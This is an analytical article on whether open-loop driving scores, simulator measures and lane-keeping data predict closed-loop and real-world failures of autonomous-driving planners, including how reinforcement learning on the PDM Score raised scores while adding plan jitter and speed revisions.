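|---|---|---|---|---|---|
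| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 91.9 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 96.8 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between the PDM Score and the Driving Score was 0.90 (*p* = 0.002). The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone, 0.71 for drivable area, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for collisions. Comfort was at least 99.9 for every planner, so these data cannot be used to test whether smooth driving predicts success.

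Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and the Driving Score across seven planners, which is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.43). Ranking the values in their table gives −0.14, so the printed figure seems to be a mistake, though the conclusion is the same. With only seven planners, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the result does not rule out a useful relationship. It also depends heavily on one old planner with a large error. Without that planner, the correlation becomes +0.37, meaning planners with larger errors tended to drive better.

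The two correlations come from different closed-loop protocols and different groups of models, with only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt in both groups. The PDM Score ranks those three in the same order as their closed-loop results, while displacement error reverses that order.

### How far to trust the 0.90

With eight planners, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.90 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.98. For collisions, it runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. The PDM Score is very probably related to the Driving Score, but there is too little data to establish that progress is a better predictor than collisions. Wang and colleagues also get a correlation of 0.90 by multiplying the average collision, drivable-area and progress terms, or by adding only the last two. Several formulas tie because there are few planners to rank.

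The closed-loop results mostly come from single runs, and the same planner's score can vary by about five points between runs. Hydra-MDP and WoTE are less than two points apart, and Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 are just over two. If a second run reversed the order within both pairs, the correlation would fall to 0.86.

The planners also differ in architecture, sensors and training. Newer planners tend to do better on both benchmarks, which can produce a high correlation even if the PDM Score poorly predicts which of two planners from the same generation will do better in closed loop.

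SafeDrive is the clearest exception. It ranks third on the PDM Score but fifth in closed loop. It beats Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 on every NAVSIM term that Wang and colleagues compare, yet both did better in closed loop, so no score that increases with these terms could rank the three correctly. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's closed-loop result to excessive caution, which leads to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because SafeDrive made more progress on the recordings than Hydra-NeXt or VADv2. They also say that the closed-loop protocol reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the Driving Score.

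Under the other protocol, each slow-driving infraction multiplies the Driving Score by 0.7. Even without that penalty, the score depends on how much of the route the car completes, so it is unsurprising that progress predicts the score well. For example, a car that hits another vehicle and then finishes the route scores 60, while one that gets stuck halfway without breaking any rule scores 50.

The Driving Score is a poor substitute for a departure rate. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiment, the share of the distance covered had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance driven between infractions, so a predictor of one may not predict the other. The drivable-area term is the most natural candidate for predicting departures, but Wang and colleagues did not compare it with how often each planner left the road.

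### One family of models at different sizes

Comparing models that differ only in scale removes many of these complications. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo trained 84 versions of a single network design, using about 447,000 hours of human driving. The versions ranged from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, and their training computation varied more than a hundredfold.

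For the closed-loop test, they gave the networks a route to follow and ran them in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users replayed recorded movements, and others reacted to the car. Ten times a second, the network generated 128 possible futures, chose one and drove the first tenth of a second of it. The number of failed scenarios η fell steadily as training computation *C* increased, and it fitted the curve

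$$\eta(C) = aC^b + K$$

where *b* is negative and *K* is the number of failures that would remain however much computation went into training. Open-loop errors fell in a similar way, and the team concluded that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

The team also adjusted the networks to be about equally assertive, so that each had a similar ratio of runs in which it got much further than the human driver to runs in which it fell well behind. Wang and colleagues could not make this adjustment with published results, so differences in caution could affect their rankings.

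Wang and colleagues write that the relationship found in the Waymo study does not hold across architectures, but Baniodeh and colleagues did not test that. They suggest that differences in architecture, size and training objective may explain why earlier comparisons found no clear relationship. Codevilla and colleagues' results show that the relationship can be irregular at small scale even within one design. When they increased the training data from 5 to 25 hours, the share of trips completed in the familiar town rose from 60% to 76%, even though mean squared error also rose, from 0.0005 to 0.0007.

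More training computation improved both the open-loop and closed-loop scores in Waymo's study, so the two would move together even if neither otherwise predicted the other. A tester would have to compare models trained with the same amount of computation to find out whether an open-loop score helps to choose between them. Waymo also counted a run as a failure only if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so a car that drifted over the edge of its lane and carried on at the right speed would have passed.

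## Whether the measures carry over to physical cars

Almost all the closed-loop tests described so far took place in simulators. A car may weave in a simulator but hold its lane on a real road, or vice versa, because the camera images, steering hardware and tyres differ. The most direct check is to run the same test in both places and compare the measurements.

### The same track in a room and in a simulator

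In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues laid out an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 cm wide for the Donkey Car, and rebuilt it in the simulator from a photograph. A person drove 30 laps of each track to collect training data. The team trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and a third network, Epoch, once on the real images and once on the simulated ones. Each comparison is therefore between two separately trained copies of a design, and some of the differences may come from how the person drove on each track. All six networks then drove 50 laps at up to 5 km/h without leaving the track.

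The simulator logs cross-track error, but the physical car has no sensor for it, so the team estimated it from camera images. They took simulated images with known positions, used one network to make them look real, and trained a second network to estimate the car's position from these altered images. They tested the second network on real images taken while the car stood still at five known distances from the middle of the track. The average error was 2.3 cm, about 9% of the distance from the middle of the track to its edge. The test did not include images taken while the car was moving, which may be blurred.

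The table shows how the physical car differed from the simulated one. The effect sizes are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values.

| Network | Steering angle | Cross-track error | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Not significant | Significant, small | Significant, negligible |
| Chauffeur | Not significant | Significant, large | Significant, small |
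| Epoch | Not significant | Significant, negligible | Significant, large |

The physical car followed a less smooth path, with sharper angles and more frequent steering corrections. Its networks' predictions were also more uncertain, as measured by Monte Carlo dropout. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are noisier, that physical steering parts are less precise, and that the car responds to each command with a delay. At the car's top speed of 1.4 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second would mean the car travelled 14 cm before a correction took effect, more than a quarter of the track's width.

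The study did not test these causes separately. Epoch had the largest rise in uncertainty but the smallest difference in position, which one would not expect if noisy images were the main cause.

### Why matching steering angles prove little

A non-significant result means only that the test did not detect a difference. To show that two cars steer equivalently, a researcher has to choose a margin too small to matter and show that the confidence interval for the real difference lies within it. Stocco and colleagues did not do this. They report high statistical power, but power depends on the size of the difference being tested for, which they don't give. For a full-size car, the margin would have to be smaller than 0.6 degrees, since a difference of that size can move the car a metre off its line.

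The study used the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than values in the other. If one car steers between −2 and +2 degrees and another between −10 and +10, neither car's angles tend to be higher, so the test can miss the difference. The average steering angles were also likely to match anyway, because any car that completes a lap of this track turns through the same 360 degrees over about the same distance. A distribution, like an average error, also does not record the order of the steering commands.

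The statistically significant results also need care, because fifty laps at 21 frames a second give at least 8,000 frames, and successive frames are nearly identical, so even a trivial difference can be significant. The effect sizes are more informative, but they compare only averages. If the team kept the sign of the cross-track error, a car could weave twice as widely around the same average line and the effect size would be zero. Epoch's negligible difference therefore doesn't rule out more weaving.

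### Failures in the simulator and on the track

Stocco and colleagues then made the networks fail by corrupting the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur and fog, at five strengths each. This gave 285 runs in each environment.

| Result | Simulator | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 |
| Left the track and recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the track for good | 152 | 191 |

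The car left the track in about as many runs in the simulator (197) as on the physical track (206). The main difference was that the simulated car got back on the track in 23% of those runs and the physical car in only 7%. An excursion that looks like a near-failure in a simulator may therefore end the run for a physical car.

For each corruption, the team also scored how severe the failure was and how early in the lap it happened. The physical and simulated cars' scores matched in 58% of cases. The physical car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%.

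Adversarial attacks, which are small image changes calculated to push the steering one way, had the opposite pattern. They caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated runs but only 22 of 36 physical ones. Chauffeur failed 8 of its 12 simulated runs and none of its physical ones.

The team also tried to predict which simulator successes would fail on the physical car. Of 86 such successes, 25 failed. Repeating only the 42 with above-median uncertainty in the simulator on the car caught 21 of the 25 failures, while choosing 42 at random would have caught about 12. But strongly corrupted images probably cause both more uncertainty and more failures, and the study did not check whether picking the tests with the strongest corruptions would have worked as well.

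Cross-track error in the simulator did not help to choose the tests. This negative result is the most direct evidence here on whether a driving-quality measure from a simulator predicts a physical car's failures, although the team gives no numbers for it. They did not try steering angle, because its distributions had matched. That is a weak reason, since the match came from laps with clean images and is little evidence about laps with corrupted ones.

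### Separating the camera from the car's motion

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided two weaknesses of the earlier study. The same DAVE-2 network, trained on real images, drove both the physical Donkey Car and its simulated copy, and motion-capture cameras tracked the physical car to within a millimetre. The network had to avoid obstacles as well as keep to its lane.

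The simulator gave false alarms and also missed real failures. On one layout, the network completed all five physical runs but left the road in all five simulated ones. In a room that was not in its training data, it failed all three physical runs but completed all three simulated ones.

To find the cause, the team combined real and simulated parts on the first layout. When the physical car drove using simulated images, it again failed all five runs. When it used real images with virtual obstacles added, it completed all five, and its path stayed close to its path in the fully physical runs. The simulated images therefore caused these failures, not the simulated car's motion. This is less surprising given that the network had trained only on real images.

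The simulated and physical cars also followed different paths when given the same steering commands. The simulated car turned with an average radius of 0.98 metres in both directions. The physical car's radius was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left.

Calibration can reduce this kind of error. *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) describes fitting a simulator's physical parameters to recorded driving by a micromobility vehicle, which is smaller than a car. The error in the vehicle's simulated path fell from 0.85 to 0.11 metres on a figure-eight course not used in the fitting.

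### Using two simulators to predict a third

A company that tests someone else's driving software often has only general-purpose simulators, not one built to match the vehicle. Biagiola and colleagues tested whether two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, could together predict where a network would fail on its target vehicle. They used the simulated Donkey Car, which they call the digital twin, as the target and ran no tests on a physical car.

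They trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch on images from all three simulators, so the same network could drive in each. Every design had one version that used plain simulated images and one that used images translated to look real. The method works as follows:

1. A search in each simulator generates roads that bring the car close to the edge of its lane or over it. There were 10,260 roads in total.
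2. The network drives each road in the other simulator as well.
3. The program sorts the roads into a grid by their number of bends and their curvature. Each cell holds either the share of runs that failed or the average of the runs' maximum cross-track errors.
4. It combines the two simulators' grids cell by cell, multiplying the failure shares or taking the smaller of the two errors. A cell then looks dangerous only if both simulators agree.
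5. The network drives the same roads in the digital twin, and the team compares the grids.

Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates can understate how well their results match. If failures occur on the same half of a cell's roads in both simulators, the product is 0.25, even though both give the same result on every road.

The table shows how strongly each grid correlated with the twin's failure shares.

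| Network and images | Maximum error, BeamNG | Maximum error, Udacity | Maximum error, combined | Failure share, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, simulated | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| DAVE-2, translated | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, translated | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
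| Epoch, translated | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

For every network, large cross-track errors in the two simulators were correlated with failures in the twin. BeamNG alone always had a slightly higher correlation than the two simulators combined, but combining them helps a tester who doesn't know which simulator is better avoid relying on the worse one.

The maximum error, a continuous measure, had no clear advantage over counting failures. The failure share had the higher correlation for four of the six networks. The team also used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well each combined grid identified cells where the twin failed at least once. Guessing would score roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The maximum error scored between 0.46 and 0.94, and the failure share between 0.40 and 0.74. Each did better for three networks. Averaging a yes-or-no label over several runs makes it much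 less coarse.

The grids of maximum error include runs in which the car left its lane, so these results don't show that near-failures alone predict failures. A stricter test would use only the cells where every simulated run succeeded. Sharp bends increase errors in any simulator, so road curvature alone might predict the twin's failures fairly well, but the team did not report that comparison.

The correlations were mostly lower for the networks that used translated images, which also failed less often. These networks completed 95% of a set of test roads, compared with 69% for the others. For Chauffeur with translated images, the published *p*-values imply about 74 cells, which gives the combined correlation of 0.38 a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.56.

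Biagiola and colleagues support their choice of digital twin by citing the matching steering angles in *Mind the Gap!*. But their own measure was cross-track error, which *Mind the Gap!* found differed between the twin and the physical car for all three designs. Their results are reasonable evidence that cross-track error carries over from one simulator to another, but little evidence that it carries over to a physical car.

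### Lane keeping in production cars

Results from a scale car may not carry over to a full-size one either. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 of the studies report more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even those measurements don't establish which differences change the result of a test.

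OpenLKA is a collection of recordings from production cars with lane-keeping assistance. It shows how far real cars stray, but it has no simulated counterpart, so it can't show whether simulator results carry over. *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has more than 130 hours of driving in 15 car models, mostly rentals around Tampa, Florida. A later 2025 paper from the team, also called *OpenLKA*, expands the collection to 389 hours and 62 models. About 66 of those hours come from volunteers around the world and include ordinary human driving.

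A device on the windscreen recorded video and the car's internal messages without steering. Its vision software, openpilot, estimated the distance to each lane line, and the team calculated

$$\text{lane deviation} = \frac{d_{\text{left}}+d_{\text{right}}}{2}$$

where distances to the right are positive. If the left line is at −1.5 metres and the right line at +1.9, the result is 0.2, which means that the car is 20 cm to the left of the lane centre.

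In normal conditions, the cars typically stayed within about 0.15 metres of the centre. In harder conditions, the team recorded much larger deviations:

- In heavy rain, one car drifted more than a metre to the right and its lane keeping switched off.
- On pale pavement with white markings, a car moved 0.8 metres to the left while a large truck was passing on that side.
- On a sharp left-hand bend, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 metres to the right, probably because the system limits how hard or how fast it can steer.
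- Where lanes merged or split, some cars followed the wrong line, while a Ford Mach-E stayed centred.

Visibility problems, such as faded markings, accounted for more than 60% of recorded disengagements, the moments when lane keeping switched off. They may not be the main cause in ordinary driving, because the team deliberately chose difficult routes.

*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025), by the same group, finds that deviation grows roughly linearly with curvature. On a bend with a 100-metre radius, the fitted slope adds about 8 cm of deviation towards the outside, so the drift of 1.2 metres was far from typical. Skilled human drivers instead moved towards the inside of bends, and some moved away from large vehicles. Cross-track error from the lane centre would count both movements as worse driving.

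The measurements are probably least reliable when lane markings are faded or low-contrast, which is also when they matter most. Such markings are harder for the car's own system to detect, and they lower openpilot's confidence in where the lines are. The team checked that the estimated lane width stayed constant and that changes in deviation matched the car's sideways speed. Neither check would reveal an error that shifted both lines by the same constant amount.

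### A failure label made from the measure

To study failures, Wang and colleagues selected driving in which the car deviated from the lane centre by more than 0.25 metres or lane keeping disengaged. They called a deviation above 0.65 metres, or any disengagement, a critical failure. In a lane 3.35 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide is 0.52 metres from the nearer lane line at the first limit and 0.12 metres from it at the second.

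This label can't be used to test whether lane deviation predicts failure, because the label is itself partly calculated from lane deviation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 stretches of driving count as failures, 80 because of a large deviation and 20 because of a disengagement alone. A rule that flags every stretch with a maximum deviation above 0.25 metres would catch 80 of the 100 failures with no false alarms. It would do just as well if the recorded positions were random numbers. The mean and standard deviation of lateral position would also look somewhat more predictive than they are, because they are calculated from the same positions.

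Wang and colleagues predicted failures from conditions such as road curvature, speed, lane markings and weather. They found that the risk of deviation rose markedly on bends with a radius below about 170 metres.

The same problem can arise in simulators when a car counts as off-road once its cross-track error exceeds a limit, as in *Mind the Gap!*. Biagiola and colleagues avoided this by taking the measure from two simulators and the failures from a third, and Sharifi and colleagues did so by using earlier values to forecast later ones.

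Disengagements may be a less independent label than they seem, even though they come from the car's own messages. The drivers were ready to take over whenever the car drifted too far, so if a takeover switches lane keeping off, a large deviation will often come before a disengagement simply because the driver reacted to it. A fairer test would count only disengagements the system started itself, take the measurements several seconds before each one, and compare them with measurements from another drive by the same car model on the same road. The OpenLKA recordings contain many of the signals needed, and the team suggests using them to develop warnings of unstable lane keeping, but it has not reported such a test.

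Crashes would be an even better label, but the OpenLKA performance study doesn't include any. It cites earlier research in which cars with lane-departure warnings had 11% to 21% fewer relevant crashes. This suggests that preventing departures prevents some crashes, but not that a car that weaves more is more likely to crash. The first OpenLKA dataset covers about 7,000 km, while showing that an automated car matches the human fatality rate would take hundreds of millions of kilometers. Manufacturers have far more driving data, but they seldom share their failure records.

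## What happens when planners are trained to raise the score

Across eight planners, the PDM Score gave much the same ranking as a closed-loop benchmark. Developers now also train planners to raise the score, which a planner can do either by driving better or by changing in ways that the score doesn't penalise. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less informative once people optimise for it. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem by comparing planners before and after such training.

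### Learning from a score

Most of these planners first learn to imitate human drivers. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the planner generates several plans and becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, describe the procedure for Qwen-Drive, a planner built on a vision-language model. For each recorded scene, Qwen-Drive generates eight plans. Plan *i* earns a reward $R_i$, and the training program compares it with the rest of the group:

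$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes plans with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Only differences in reward within the group affect training. If all eight plans avoid collisions, stay on the road and pass the comfort test, comfort adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out. Training then does not favor a smooth plan over one that barely passes the test.

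### Heading jitter before and after training

Zhu and colleagues measured how much the plans themselves wobble. Each plan has eight positions half a second apart, and $\theta_i$ is the direction of the straight segment leading to position *i*. Heading jitter, in radians, is

$$D_{\text{jitter}} = \sum_{i=2}^{7} |\theta_{i+1} - 2\theta_i + \theta_{i-1}|$$

A plan that is straight or bends steadily has zero jitter, because its heading changes by the same amount at every step. If the segments point alternately 1.2 degrees to the left and right of the road, the jitter is 0.50. At 4 degrees it is 1.68, and a car following that plan exactly at 36 km/h would zigzag by about 35 cm. The measure is less reliable when the car is hardly moving, because a tiny shift in one position can then turn a segment by a large angle.

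The table gives averages over 12,146 recorded scenes, before and after optimisation. The lane-keeping figure is the average result of the half-metre, two-second rule described earlier, which counts towards the extended score but not the PDM Score.

| Planner | PDM Score | Heading jitter | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.860 → 0.802 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.857 → 0.832 |
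| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.860 → 0.840 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.863 → 0.851 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.875 → 0.866 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.813 → 0.827 |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.39 → 0.25 | 0.849 → 0.840 |

The planners use the score differently. GTRS-Dense learns to predict the score for many possible plans, and TOAD searches for a better-scoring plan while driving, without further training. The other five rows compare an imitation-trained version of each planner with one that went through reinforcement learning. For DiffusionDrive, these are two successive releases. The changes in TOAD's score and GTRS-Dense's jitter are too small to distinguish from zero.

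ReCogDrive-2B, whose vision-language model has about two billion parameters, shows the pattern most clearly. Its score rose by 0.042, but its jitter more than tripled and its lane keeping got worse. *ReCogDrive* (2025), which introduced the planner, reports a gain of 0.028 from reinforcement learning and describes the plotted example plans as smooth.

The higher scores also reflect real improvements. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning raised the scores of three versions of ReCogDrive-2B mainly because more plans stayed on the road and made progress. Between 52% and 57% of the gain came from plans that had previously scored zero for a collision or a road departure. In these open-loop tests, fewer plans left the road after training, but jitter increased.

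NoRD's score rose the most, and its jitter fell. It chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may keep its plans smooth, although Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation. It also started with the lowest score, so it had more room to improve in every respect.

### Why a plan can get worse without losing marks

The PDM Score does not measure some behaviour, including driving on the wrong side of the road. To confirm this, the team built 42 pairs of plans with the same speeds. One plan in each pair followed the route, and the other ran to one side of it, against the direction of traffic. The wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.8 metres in the wrong direction, but the average scores differed by only 0.00002. If the score included a multiplier for wrong-way driving, as the extended version does, these plans would have lost an average of 0.80.

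The standard score based on Waymo's human ratings also omits part of the plan. It checks only the positions at three and five seconds, so those in between can drift without changing the score. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training reward that checks the position at each second instead.

The PDM Score includes a pass-or-fail comfort test with limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. Braking at 0.5 m/s² earns the same comfort score as braking at 4.0 m/s², just under the limit. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, plans failed the comfort test in 410 of 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14%. No plan could fail one of the test's six checks, because the motion model always gave the car's sideways acceleration as zero.

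These limits are so generous that many plans tie for the top score. DiffusionDrive's second version generates 800 candidate plans, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes several of them shared the top score. On average, about 147 plans tied, and their jitter ranged from about 0.4 to 7.3 radians.

A threshold can also hide changes in closed-loop driving. The team tested a planner called Plan-R1 in the nuPlan simulator. After reinforcement learning, its average peak in forward-and-backward jerk was 18% higher, but its comfort score barely changed (0.999 to 0.997). The same training made Plan-R1 leave the road less often, raising its drivable-area score from 0.942 to 0.984.

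Even a comfort term without thresholds would miss most of the jitter, because the benchmark scores the simulated car's motion rather than the plan. The car follows the plan through a tracking controller and cannot reproduce every sharp movement. After training, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

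To test how much this smoothing matters, the team replaced every position except the first and last in each plan from DiffusionDrive's second version with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This removed 70% of the jitter in one set of difficult scenes and 74% in another. The average score changed by −0.003 in the first set and +0.007 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero.

They also replaced the pass-or-fail comfort test with three graded tests. DiffusionDrive's second version still beat its first, keeping 65% to 98% of its lead, because the graded tests, like the original, scored the motion after the controller had smoothed it.

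These tests show that the score barely responds to jitter, but not that jitter is dangerous. If a car's controller removes most of the wobble, passengers will hardly feel it and the car will stay close to a smooth path.

### Inconsistent successive plans

Training did more damage to consistency between successive plans. Fu and colleagues found that extended comfort, which measures this consistency, fell from above 0.85 to 0.28 and 0.21 in two ReCogDrive comparisons and from 0.64 to 0.20 for Qwen-Drive. The extended PDM Score fell by 0.04 to 0.06 for these planners while the original score rose. NoRD again did not follow this pattern.

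In the official two-stage test, Zhu and colleagues found that the scores of both ReCogDrive sizes and Qwen-Drive changed by between −0.008 and +0.003, all indistinguishable from zero, while NoRD gained 0.079. The first three planners' extended scores did rise by just under 0.02 when the researchers rescored existing plans, but that calculation omitted the comparison between successive plans, which the official test includes.

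In closed loop, the car drives only the first part of each plan before a new one replaces it. If the planner keeps making different plans, the car may never carry out the later part of any of them. This fault can't be detected from a single open-loop plan.

### The same planners under two execution interfaces

An execution interface is the part of a simulator that turns a planned path into the car's motion. Zhu and colleagues ran five planners with two interfaces in the simulator from *World Engine* (2026). Each run lasted four seconds, and the planner made a new plan every half second from images rendered at the car's current position.

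Under direct playback, the car moves exactly to each planned position and takes its speed from the plan, whether or not a real car could do that. Under the tracking controller, the car follows the plan only as closely as a simple model of its motion allows. The PDM Score also uses the tracking controller, so the planners trained on the score had already used it in training.

The scenes, traffic and scoring settings were the same for both interfaces, and each planner produced the same first plan under both. The 288 scenes were chosen because another planner had failed in them, so departures were far more common than in ordinary driving. The table shows results before and after optimisation. The departure percentages are derived from the average drivable-area scores.

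| Planner | Score, controller | Score, playback | Departures, controller | Departures, playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 | 34% → 9% | 14% → 33% |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 | 30% → 10% | 15% → 30% |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 | 23% → 9% | 9% → 39% |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 | 45% → 27% | 34% → 20% |
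| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 | 8% → 1% | 14% → 7% |

Both sizes of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive improved under the controller but got worse under playback. For Qwen-Drive, training increased road departures from 26 to 111 under playback but cut them from 66 to 27 under the controller. NoRD and TOAD improved under both.

The controller is more realistic than playback, since a real car has inertia and cannot jump to whatever speed a plan contains. The playback results are therefore a poor estimate of what these planners would do on a road. They still show that an improvement measured with one interface can become a loss with another, so a developer who moves a planner to a car with a different controller can't assume that the gain will carry over.

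Results from other simulators are more encouraging. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen-Drive in 916 closed-loop scenarios in AlpaSim, where reinforcement learning halved the off-road rate from 24% to 12%. The car's progress also fell, from 54% to 48%, which gave it slightly fewer chances to leave the road but probably doesn't explain the halving. Zhou and colleagues still warn against treating the PDM Score as a direct proxy for interactive driving. *DriveReward* (2026) reports that training a planner on PDM Scores predicted by another network raised its Driving Score on the closed-loop Bench2Drive benchmark from 40.2 to 51.4.

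### Whether jitter caused the departures

There is only weak evidence that training made the plans jittery, and that the controller hid the jitter until playback exposed it and sent the cars off the road. Jitter rose in the three planners that got worse under playback and fell in the two that improved. But if jitter were unrelated to which three planners got worse, this match would still occur by chance one time in ten. Two of those three are also different sizes of the same planner, which weakens the evidence further.

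The sizes of the changes fit less well, because Qwen-Drive had by far the smallest rise in jitter of the three, 0.07 radians, but the largest loss under playback. To limit jitter, Zhou and colleagues generated variations of a plan from slow, smooth waves instead of moving each position independently. These variations averaged about 1.7 metres along the road and 0.26 metres across it. That difference may explain why the new irregularities in Qwen-Drive's plans were mostly in speed, but nobody has tested this.

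Zhu and colleagues traced Qwen-Drive's behaviour under playback to repeated upward revisions of speed. If $\hat{v}_k(t)$ is the speed that plan *k* contains for *t* seconds ahead, and $v_k$ is the car's speed when it makes that plan, then

$$v_{k+1}-v_k = \underbrace{\hat{v}_{k-1}(1)-\hat{v}_{k-1}(0.5)}_{\text{change already planned}} + \underbrace{\hat{v}_k(0.5)-\hat{v}_{k-1}(1)}_{\text{revision}}$$

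Suppose a plan has the car reach 7 m/s after half a second and slow to 6 m/s after one second. Playback sets the car to 7 m/s, and the planner plans again. If the new plan begins by accelerating to 9 m/s, the planned slowdown doesn't happen. The planned change was −1 m/s and the revision added 3 m/s, so the car ends up 2 m/s faster.

In an earlier set of 287 playback runs, 83% of the trained planner's plans included a slowdown between half a second and one second ahead. Yet all seven revisions were upward in 196 of the runs, whereas this happened in one run before training. In one example, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s (about 38 miles per hour) in four seconds and left the road at a junction. The imitation-trained version stopped first, then reached the same junction at 3.3 m/s and stayed on the road.

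In the main comparison, the trained planner's revisions averaged +2.2 m/s under playback and +0.6 m/s under the controller. A plausible reason is that the simulated car can't match the initial burst, so the next plan starts from a lower speed.

A separate test also suggests that roughness within a single plan did not cause the large loss in score. When the car followed the trained Qwen-Drive's first plan for the full four seconds without replanning, switching from the controller to playback lowered the average score by only 0.005. The large loss appeared only when the planner kept making new plans.

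Jitter could still have contributed to ReCogDrive's departures, since it rose much more there. But in earlier playback runs, the share of plans that moved the car forward and then backward within the first second also rose, from 18% to 36% for the 2B version and from 8% to 35% for the 8B version. Reversing turns a segment's heading by about 180 degrees, so these plans also have high jitter, and the measure can't distinguish them from plans that merely wobble.

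Jitter also gives the wrong prediction under the controller. ReCogDrive-2B's jitter more than tripled in the open-loop test, but its departures under the controller fell from 34% to 9%. The rise in jitter alone was not enough to predict whether departures would rise or fall.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the controller may suppress variations in the plans that matter under playback, but they do not isolate a cause. They smoothed plans only in open-loop tests. Smoothing ReCogDrive's plans before each playback step would be more informative. If departures fell while speeds stayed the same, jitter would have been part of the problem.
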